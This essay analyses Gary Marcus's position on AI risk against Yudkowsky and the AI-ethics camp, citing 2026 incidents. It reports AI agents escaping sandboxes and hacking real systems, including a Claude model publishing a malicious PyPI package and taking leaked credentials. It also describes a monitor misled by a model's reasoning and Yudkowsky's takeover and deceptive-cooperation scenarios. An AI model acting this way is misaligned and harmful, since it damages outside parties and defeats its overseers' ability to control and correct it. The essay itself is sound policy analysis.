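# Gary Marcus's position between AI doomers, boosters and the AI-ethics camp

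## Why Marcus thinks unreliable AI is dangerous

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs). These systems learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they form the core of products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In May 2023 he testified at the US Senate hearing on AI, which PBS News Hour covered in *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed*. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out in September 2024. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the book's complaint that AI companies want the public to absorb the damage from their products while the companies pay nothing.

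Marcus does not fit well into the doomer, booster or AI-ethics camps. "Doomer" is a common and often hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, usually through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. "Booster" is a critic's label for someone who promotes AI's promise and plays down its limits. The AI-ethics camp includes researchers like Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who focus on present harms such as bias, exploited labour and concentrated power. Marcus doubts that LLMs lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle new problems about as flexibly as people do, but he still thinks they are dangerous. He wants strict regulation, and since September 2026 he has called for a boycott.

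### Mediocre AI

Marcus gave his reasons in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just said in public that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity. Marcus passed the worry on approvingly, and people asked whether he had changed his mind about LLMs. He hadn't. Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, answered that he still saw them as an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and that the danger he had in mind didn't depend on AGI at all. His argument goes roughly like this:

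1. How much harm someone or something can do depends on power as well as intelligence, and power often comes down to access.
2. LLMs are unreliable, and nobody has much control over them.
3. Companies are putting LLMs in front of enormous numbers of people and connecting them to the outside world.
4. So LLMs can do great harm without being superintelligent.

Marcus supported the first premise with the example of a fool with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world with modest intelligence and far too much access. History also has plenty of people of ordinary ability who caused disasters. His evidence for the second premise was that Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 fluently stated falsehoods. For the third, he pointed to Adept.AI, which had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any software tool. He used the term "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, to name the danger from unreliable AI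 that companies deploy widely and give access to the world.

Marcus sketched how propaganda and LLM-assisted terrorism could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen, killing many people and possibly wrecking civilisation. He didn't claim to know the odds. He said a 1% figure he had floated on Twitter was only a thought experiment, though he was sure the probability wasn't zero. He also rejected the idea that people must rank AI against other dangers before acting on it, arguing that doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

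Step 4 follows, and premise 1 is hard to dispute, but the example is a problem. The fool has the codes because somebody handed them over, so the size of the danger depends on what people choose to connect. But intelligence can also be a way of getting access. If a system can find its own way into a network, it has more power than anyone decided to give it, and Marcus's two variables, intelligence and power, are no longer independent. He wrote in 2023 that he was not worried about this in the near term, but the events of 2026 make it harder to set aside.

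### Accidents and misuse

The essay combines two routes to harm that need separate treatment. In an accident, an unreliable system does something its user never wanted, such as deleting records or giving dangerous advice. In misuse, a criminal or a state wants the harm and uses the system to help cause it. Most of the essay's examples are of misuse, although the phrase "mediocre AI" suggests accidents. Many of the examples come from a Europol report published that week, including phishing at greater scale, imitating particular people's style of speech, and helping terrorists gather information.

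Unreliability plainly causes accidents, but it should also make AI harder to misuse. Marcus has made a similar point himself. Zuckerman (2025), in *Govern or be governed*, took notes on a talk in which Marcus described LLMs as terrible in novel situations with too little information, and invited China to use them to plan its invasion of Taiwan. According to the notes, the worst to expect was a flood of badly written boilerplate. This raises the question of why LLMs would be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist if they are so useless to military planners.

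Marcus came closest to a good reply on American public television at the end of August 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's software agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were "fundamentally not actually that smart", he told Brangham and Norris in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. But developers had added loops that make a system try again until it succeeds, he said, and more agents hacking means more risk. If an attack works one time in fifty, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Mediocre AI can therefore be useful to a phisher, who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, even if it is too erratic for a hospital to use for prescriptions, where every failure would matter.

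This reply also defends the joke about Taiwan, because an invasion can be attempted only once. But it doesn't cover everything Marcus fears. Repetition helps only when a failed attempt loses little and success is easy to recognise, as in fraud or hacking. Making a pathogen is more like the invasion, because each attempt takes laboratory work, it's hard to tell whether it succeeded, and a mistake can kill the person making it. Anyone attempting it needs advice that is mostly right. Marcus can say that LLMs are, in his own later words, "often spectacularly correct", and that a skilled criminal can weed out the errors, but then his argument depends on systems much more capable than the ones he mocks.

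### The boycott

Marcus published his call for a boycott on 9 September 2026, during a public scare about AI. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had resigned with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (making a superintelligent AI system do what people intend and value).

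In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) treated Hubinger's statement and a similar one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as the signal to act. This is slightly odd, because he doesn't share the forecast. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes his view that Coxon was wrong about timing and tended to exaggerate, but was plausible about how the labs think. Marcus relies on the insiders' admission that they have no plan, which he can accept while rejecting the 10% figure.

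Marcus's own estimate in the post is "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, but people use the term for different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, while the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios covers things going "really, really badly". Marcus means extinction, which he thinks is unlikely because humans are too scattered and resilient. P(dystopia) is his term for the probability that AI makes society much worse without ending humanity. In the post, it also includes sudden catastrophes that do immense harm but leave survivors, such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that AI disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He gives no number for either term, so readers can't compare his "high" precisely with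 another person's 10%.

In the post, Marcus asks labs to pause building, "or at least deploying", what he calls incorrigible AI, and to stop giving it access to the internet. He means AI that people cannot trust or align to human values, whereas writers on AI safety normally call a system incorrigible if it resists its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. A chatbot that invents court cases is incorrigible in his sense even if it shuts down the moment its operator presses the button. His pause would therefore cover today's LLMs in general, including those that have never resisted their operators.

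Marcus doesn't want a permanent ban, even on superintelligence. The boycott could end once the frontier labs "get their house in order", by which he means reliability and trustworthiness, together with better political answers, but he sets no test for whether a lab has done so. He opens the post by declaring that the time has come for a boycott, yet further down he only leans towards one, as a last resort. He would prefer government action but has lost faith in getting it. Senators seemed eager in 2023, he recalls, but nothing substantial has come to a vote. In response to the objection that China would carry on, he says it's time to make a deal with China.

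Marcus wants AI that follows instructions reliably and consistently, and he thinks that means making determinism the central technical aim. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. An LLM produces probabilities for what comes next, and products usually pick among the likely continuations partly at random. Marcus observes that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own.

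That is true, but determinism can't be the whole reason. An operator can make an LLM nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most likely continuation, and it will then give the same wrong answer every time. A route planner can't hack anything, so by the logic of Marcus's 2023 essay, its clean record may be due more to its lack of access than to how it computes. He seems to want behaviour that people can predict and check in advance, and explicit rules help with that. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises his preferred design, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He argues there that the big companies have quietly begun to adopt such methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. If so, his remedy may not require the return to "square one" that the boycott post proposes.

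### Harms and rules

Six weeks after the boycott post, Marcus (2026) listed harms that generative AI had already done in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* They include deepfake pornography of people who never consented, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, "cognitive surrender" (people letting the machine think for them), governments' subtle influence on what LLMs say, and the taking of artists' and writers' work. He added a wave of hacks that some were calling "Black October". He conceded that the effects on jobs had been more modest than some people expected, and that friends of his get a lot out of the technology, mainly for coding. Still, he thought it was no longer hard to argue that generative AI had done society more harm than good.

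Very few of the harms on that list are accidents. In deepfakes, phishing and surveillance, the technology does what somebody wanted, and the complaint about artists would stand even if LLMs never made an error. The list is a serious case against the industry, but it gives little support to the view that the problem is unreliability.

The rules Marcus asked for that autumn deal more with companies' conduct than with the design of their models. He told Brangham and Norris that AI needs a duty, like the one in finance, to follow best practices that change over time. For now, he thinks those should include monitoring what agents do and making sure that sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a system off the internet, work. He thinks a company that neglects these practices and causes harm should face criminal liability. This follows from the complaint in his book, since liability makes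 the firm bear the consequences of the harm it causes. Marcus thought OpenAI's agents were a good illustration of why such rules are needed. One of them had written that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", and no monitor acted on it.

He kept making this demand after calling for the boycott. PBS News reported his objection to self-regulation in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) on 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. A week later, on Fox Business, he predicted that AI would cost lives. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he found the White House's safety frameworks insufficient too.

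### Two cases from 2026

In the boycott post, Marcus warned readers not to misinterpret him. He wrote that the issue is that current and near-future machines are "too unreliable", not that they are "too smart". Two sets of tests from 2026 offer some evidence on this claim.

Anthropic published the more detailed account in September 2026. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To buy a number, the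 model tried credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

Much of this fits Marcus's argument. Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning (explaining away evidence that the systems were real) and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, and neither comes from too much intelligence. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. Poor containment also contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames operational security as well as the models' behaviour, much as Marcus did in OpenAI's case. But better containment would not have been enough. In a separate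 test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Other details fit Marcus's argument less well. The PyPI attack took skill and persistence, and a truly mediocre system would have got stuck at the phone number. Mythos 5 also had to work its way to the vendor's database from a connection left open by mistake, whereas the fool is handed the nuclear codes.

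Marcus's explanation of why agents misbehave is also open to doubt. On PBS he said that they don't understand an instruction such as "don't steal credentials". Anthropic tested something close to this by restarting the models partway through the incidents and editing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, went ahead much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the signs of a real network grew clearer, even while acknowledging possible harm, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the history were much more likely to conclude that they came from a real system. The model seems to have understood the evidence well enough, but to have reasoned in a way that favoured finishing the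 task. Anthropic found no single root cause, so Marcus's explanation remains possible, but it is no longer the obvious one.

Marcus says LLMs are as untrustworthy now as they were in 2022. In Anthropic's re-creation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A system with a 30% rate still shouldn't be trusted, but the drop suggests that developers can change the behaviour through training, without abandoning LLMs.

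In light of the episode, Marcus's demand for monitoring seems sensible but underspecified. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it read the model's written reasoning and treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. Without access to that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Both versions would have satisfied a rule that only requires monitoring.

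The other case is harder for him. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, which has no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions were generous, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of around one in five. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)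 reports that the result led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The models did what the test asked of them, so unreliability isn't what makes that result frightening. A more reliable version would be more dangerous in a criminal's hands. Marcus's remedy doesn't address this danger, because AI that follows instructions reliably and consistently will follow a thief's instructions too, and making it deterministic wouldn't change that.

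Marcus does have an answer, but it applies "unreliable" to a model's safeguards rather than its abilities. The AI Security Institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. In a public product, those safeguards are meant to stop a thief from using the model's skills, but a filter that works nearly every time will still fail against someone who can keep trying, just as a clumsy phisher who makes enough attempts will eventually fool someone. Unreliable safeguards on a capable system are a real danger, and Marcus's demands for monitoring and liability directly address it. But the danger exists only because the underlying system is so capable, which Marcus leaves out of his diagnosis.

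## Marcus and Yudkowsky on human extinction

Capability is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for about two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He and Marcus debated this in July 2023 on Coleman Hughes's podcast. The third guest was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson's transcript, *Will AI Destroy Us?*, is the fullest record of where Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree.

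### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could kill everyone. His argument is about where the technology is heading:

1. AI capabilities keep advancing, and there is no obvious point at which they will stop.
2. Developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody understands what goes on inside.
3. This makes it very hard to give a system particular preferences, and the labs are going ahead anyway.
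4. So at some point somebody builds a system that is much smarter than humanity and doesn't care about people one way or the other.
5. That system pursues whatever it does want, and people die as a result. They take up space and resources, they might build rival AIs, and they can't live on a planet that its power plants have overheated.
6. The first serious mistake kills everyone, so nobody gets to learn from it.

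Yudkowsky concludes that the world has to stop training more powerful AI. He thinks the shutdown must be worldwide because a superintelligence wouldn't harm only the country that built it. The treaty he proposed would put all chips capable of training AI in licensed, monitored data centres, and forbid training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The limit might fall as algorithms improve. If North Korea stole a shipment of chips and built its own data centre, the signatories would have to be ready to destroy it by conventional means.

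### Marcus's answers

Marcus accepted that smarter-than-human AI will come, but said it could take 10 years, 50, 100 or even a thousand. He also argued that machines don't advance along a single scale, because "intelligence is not a one-dimensional variable".

Neither point weakens Yudkowsky's argument much. If superintelligence arrives later, researchers have more time, but that doesn't change what happens when it arrives. His argument also doesn't require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale, because a system that beat everyone at strategy, invention and manipulating people would be dangerous even if it were hopeless at other things. Marcus was willing to assume such machines for the sake of argument, and asked what they would do.

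Marcus thought Yudkowsky was anthropomorphising. He said that AI systems so far have no wants beyond what people program into them, and that being very smart doesn't make a machine malicious or deceitful. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't predicting malice. In his view, training a system to succeed tends to give it goals, because wanting things is an effective way of getting them, and nothing ensures that those goals include human survival. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeat the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using a chess engine as an example. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that an engine that lays traps and defends its pieces behaves as though it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.

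Marcus's answer addresses malice but not indifference. He had already conceded that people program a system to do X and it does X′, which is close to X but not the same. A system indifferent to human survival is one whose X′ takes no account of people. He can fairly dispute that this would happen by default. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction and produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer watching it who could pause it, run tests and make changes. That's a good reason to think the analogy overstates how far an AI's goals will stray, though engineers can still miss things.

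Marcus then asked why developers couldn't hard-code a rule against annihilating humanity. "We don't know how," Yudkowsky said, and Marcus agreed. He thought everything depended on whether that problem gets solved before smart machines arrive. He was hopeful, and gave an example from biology. Almost every biologist in the early 1900s thought genes were proteins, but progress came quickly once Oswald Avery's experiments had corrected the mistake. Marcus thought alignment research was similarly stuck because researchers were working on LLMs, which he considered a dead end for alignment.

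Developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and Aaronson thought this gave them at least a semblance of morality that might extend to new situations. Marcus and Yudkowsky both thought it was mostly cosmetic, but for different reasons. Marcus pointed to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's rules, for instance by asking for a bomb recipe as part of a play. He thought they showed that the model doesn't understand the rule. Yudkowsky expected developers to fix jailbreaks before the end of the world. He thought a smarter model would know perfectly well what its operators want, but worried that it might not care.

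The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 fit Yudkowsky's version a little better, because Mythos 5 seems to have understood more than it acted on. But they are weak evidence for a machine with its own plans.

### One try or many

All three guests agreed that humanity is in deep trouble if it gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Marcus didn't believe it would get only one. He expected researchers to have time to experiment with simulations and with simpler systems that show the same faults, and suggested they could even learn something from studying sociopaths. Yudkowsky asked how an honest person with an IQ of 70 would outwit a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus said this was unfair, because lots of people with IQs of 150 could work on the problem together.

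Yudkowsky's better reply was that a sufficiently smart system would know not to reveal its intentions early. It would cooperate until it could win, so it would pass the tests. He said you wouldn't trust somebody with a billion dollars just because they had passed up the chance to steal five dollars. Aaronson answered that anyone who did steal a billion had probably done something dishonest before. Hughes added that small frauds lead people to build the controls that stop big ones.

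Marcus's point that intelligence has many dimensions is more useful here. If AI gets good at breaking into things well before it gets good at hiding its intentions, people will see failures they survive. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying that a system smart in some ways and dumb in others might make an early grab for power and fail. The break-ins of 2026 show dangerous skill appearing in systems that made no attempt at concealment, though they were not grabs for power. Kraus also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone.

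Aaronson described research on a kind of lie detector for language models, and Yudkowsky asked what would happen after it detected a lie. He predicted that the labs would keep building anyway so as not to fall behind China. Marcus said he was worried about exactly that.

At the roundtable, Marcus conceded that the alignment problem was real and under-researched, and agreed that current trends were producing less controllable machines. He thought it was far too early to bomb data centres, but wanted governments to start drafting treaties immediately, while there was still time to build institutions. He had already proposed an international agency for AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed the idea before the Senate.

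Marcus also suggested not building GPT-5, or at least GPT-6, until developers could control versions of GPT-4 that people had deliberately made malicious. Yudkowsky objected that a system could pass this test and still wipe out humanity. Marcus granted that, but thought failing the test was reason enough to pause. Yudkowsky's statement that resonated most with Marcus was "We don't have a plan", a complaint Marcus repeated in his boycott call three years later.

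Marcus and Aaronson both said they disagreed with Yudkowsky's certainty about human extinction. Yudkowsky called extinction "a certainty on the present tech", allowing only for the chance that his whole model was wrong. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%.

### Human resilience

Marcus argues that it would be very hard to kill every human being, and this argument depends on almost none of his other views. At the roundtable he mentioned people in Antarctica, who would be out of harm's way, and people whose bodies would respond differently to a pathogen. He developed the point in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the Times Literary Supplement. According to his later summary, he argued there that humans are too resilient and too geographically and genetically diverse to be annihilated. If machines tried to take over, people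 would fight back and take casualties, but some would survive.

Marcus did not dismiss the book in his review. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, had called it the most important book of the decade, while the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short note announcing the review, Marcus wrote that the truth was somewhere in between and advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He was less patient a year later. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that even if you grant that machines are superintelligent, want to take over and can't be unplugged, you still have to explain how the last people die. He said he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. He found the book's account weak and unconvincing, and complained that doomers don't know the slightest thing about how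 war works.

Being scattered protects people well against accidents and plagues. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that humanity lives in 1,000 isolated communities, and that a disaster has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently. The chance that it destroys all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if whatever caused the disaster then goes after the survivors, with the same odds, each community has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving both rounds, and the chance that nobody is left rises to about 90%.

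Humanity's record of surviving plagues and accidents is little evidence of how it would do against an intelligent opponent, which, unlike a virus, could plan a second attack. Marcus reasons similarly about hacking agents, which become dangerous because they can keep trying. In his 2023 article for Time, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity doesn't "dust itself off and try again" after a failure with superhuman AI.

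Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. The superintelligence they describe could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody has imagined. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology labs and starts a pandemic. It later invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Hiding in Antarctica would not protect people from that last stage, because the machines don't have to look for survivors.

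The story depends on a lot going right for Sable. Kraus applies to the plot a point Marcus made in 2023, that intelligence is not the same as power. AI companies could guard their models better, and biology labs could tighten their security. Cheap language models could monitor a powerful one for signs of malice. New weapons might need slow experiments, however clever the inventor. Eight billion people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents by then, might also oppose putting a single system in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans couldn't steer those other agents either, which is true only if alignment is as hard as they think.

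These obstacles make extinction less likely than Yudkowsky supposes by making it harder for an AI to win in the first place. Scattered populations, by contrast, only make it harder for an AI that has already won to kill everyone, and a patient one could probably manage it. So Marcus's low estimate has to rest mainly on his other beliefs: that superintelligence isn't close, that it won't be hostile or indifferent by default, and that there will be time to learn from mistakes. Resilience is also little comfort in itself, since Marcus would be right about extinction even if a superintelligence killed everyone except a few thousand people in Antarctica.

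### How his estimate has changed

Marcus's estimate of the risk of extinction has changed over the years. In March 2023, alongside his 1% thought experiment, he said that Yudkowsky's long-term scenarios were not inconceivable. That June he told the news agency AFP that the threat of extinction might be "overblown" for now, because "the scenarios are not that concrete" (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*). Marcus had signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in AI development, but he didn't sign the one-line statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He asked why its signatories were working on AI at all if they really believed in the risk.

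In May 2025 Marcus spent two hours debating Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira (2025), in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, describes the dispute as a p(doom) of about 50% against one of less than 1%. Marcus later recalled saying that catastrophe seemed likely but outright doom "vanishingly unlikely", partly because he didn't expect malice from AI any time soon. A year after the debate, Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, rested his case on three claims: "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, nobody will align the first such systems, and the eventual equilibrium is lethal even with aligned ones. Much of the gap comes from the word "godlike", since human resilience may matter a lot against an AI that is merely very clever but hardly matters against a godlike one.

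Two months after the debate, Marcus raised his figure to "maybe 3%" because of Elon Musk. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he was reacting to the launch of Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI that kept producing antisemitic abuse. At the launch, Musk said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it. Musk also hoped to build billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. Marcus feared that a powerful and reckless person could launch an AI that nobody controlled.

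The change came from Marcus's view of the people in charge, not his view of human resilience, since humans were no less scattered in July than in May. It's also unclear what the 3% measures, because the post opens with literal extinction but ends with the risk of "significant harm to the world", a much lower bar.

By September 2026 Marcus was calling the risk of human extinction "low" instead of 3%. He reassured Anderson Cooper, the CNN presenter, only that AI won't kill everyone by 2030. That is compatible with a 3% risk over a longer period, and he had never said what period the 3% covered.

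He had also begun to blame doomers for the state of the industry. In the Cooper post, he argued that a decade of their warnings had mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more after each warning. He offered no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to back products that enormous numbers of people use. He also listed the 2023 pause letter among the doomers' publicity successes, although he had signed it.

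### What a low p(doom) justifies

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. There is a 99% chance that nobody dies, but few people would call 80 million expected deaths a small matter. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined an advisory panel for a new institute on AI safety, he wasn't sure how worried to be, but he calculated that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). So a person can consistently think extinction is unlikely and want strict precautions.

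Marcus can get the same figure without extinction, since a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people also comes to 80 million expected deaths. Yudkowsky doesn't see the two risks as equal, and he shrugged when Marcus said at the roundtable that mediocre AI still left "a catastrophe-level problem".

His reason may be that the sum counts only people alive now. Extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, while survivors of a catastrophe can have children and rebuild. Yudkowsky said his goal was still to fill the galaxies with "complex, sapient life living happily ever after". For someone who gives much weight to those future lives, a 1% risk of extinction is far worse than a 10% risk of losing 800 million people.

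The other weakness is the 1% itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the p(doom) figures quoted in the industry. There is no record of past civilisations that built superintelligence, so nobody can count how many died. The expected deaths fall to 800,000 if the true figure is 0.01% and rise to 800 million if it is 10%. The calculation also doesn't show which precautions would work or what they would cost. Aaronson worried at the roundtable that trying to prevent a catastrophe could cause one, and the expected deaths from a war over a data centre would also have to be counted.

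## What Marcus shares with Bender and Gebru, and where they part

Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru object to putting human extinction at the centre of the debate. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Both agree with Marcus about most of what is wrong with LLMs and the companies that sell them.

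### Common ground

Bender and Gebru's best-known work is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which they wrote with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that an LLM strings words together according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean, and that readers supply the meaning because the result is fluent. They also warned of the models' financial cost, environmental harm and tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper.

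Gebru still stands by the name "stochastic parrot". Her fullest recent defence of it is an interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She said that a chatbot's answer may happen to be true but nobody can count on it, and that nothing developers have added since GPT-3 changes the underlying mechanism. Marcus similarly calls LLMs often right, unpredictably wrong and "never trustworthy".

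The parrot image has held up better as a description of how unreliable language models are than of what they can do. TIME quotes Bender as saying that expecting a system to learn things outside its training data is "expecting magic". But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network that had no planted way in, and it's hard to call that repetition. Perhaps it only recombined techniques from its training data, but if so, recombination is much more powerful than the word "parrot" suggests.

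Both sides think AI companies oversell their products, partly through their warnings about AI. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) quotes Gebru's complaint that technology leaders market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Marcus allowed in his boycott post that some of the labs' alarm "may just be marketing". Marcus and Gebru also list some of the same present harms, such as the taking of writers' and artists' work, though Gebru adds data centres' water use and chatbots' addictive effects on children. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender attacks unreliable and unjust products already in use in healthcare, education and law enforcement.

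Neither side trusts the industry to regulate itself. When President Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards on 29 September 2026, Gebru called it more of a performance, and Marcus said that self-regulation wasn't enough. Both were also unimpressed by the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Gebru argued that OpenAI had trained models to exploit weaknesses and then failed to isolate them, so they did what they were trained to do. That can't fully explain such incidents, because Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions even when British testers had deliberately given it internet access. Marcus's account allows for both a careless company and a badly behaved model.

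### The pause letter

Marcus ended up on the opposite side from Bender and Gebru in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints some of the questions behind the demand, such as whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "obsolete and replace us". The proposed pause was narrower than this language suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

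Marcus signed and promoted the letter, and gave his reasons in *The Open Letter Controversy*. He still didn't think LLMs were close to AGI, but he thought they could "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were deploying unreliable systems very quickly and without regulation. Doing nothing seemed to him the most foolish option. He added that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones.

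The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose four authors responded on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute the harm to what people and corporations do with automated systems, and call for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They were also dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter.

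In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell raised the more practical objection that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Marcus's post defends the letter against its critics in general without naming any of the four, and parts of it don't apply to them. He complained that most critics hadn't proposed an alternative, but these four had. He asked people to judge the letter by its content rather than its sponsors, but the four objected mainly to its content. He partly conceded that objection, calling concerns about the letter's "hypey-ness" legitimate, and argued only that they didn't remove the need to rein in the systems companies were already rolling out.

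But the pause wouldn't have restrained those systems, because it applied to training larger models, while the harms Marcus described came from models already in use. Bing's chatbot could have kept giving made-up answers for the whole six months. The best defence of his signature is that a pause might have given governments time to write rules, but the four authors were asking for the rules directly.

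### Does talk of catastrophe distract?

Beyond the letter, Marcus and these critics have mostly published different views rather than argued with each other. Their biggest difference is over whether talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm or strengthens the case for regulation.

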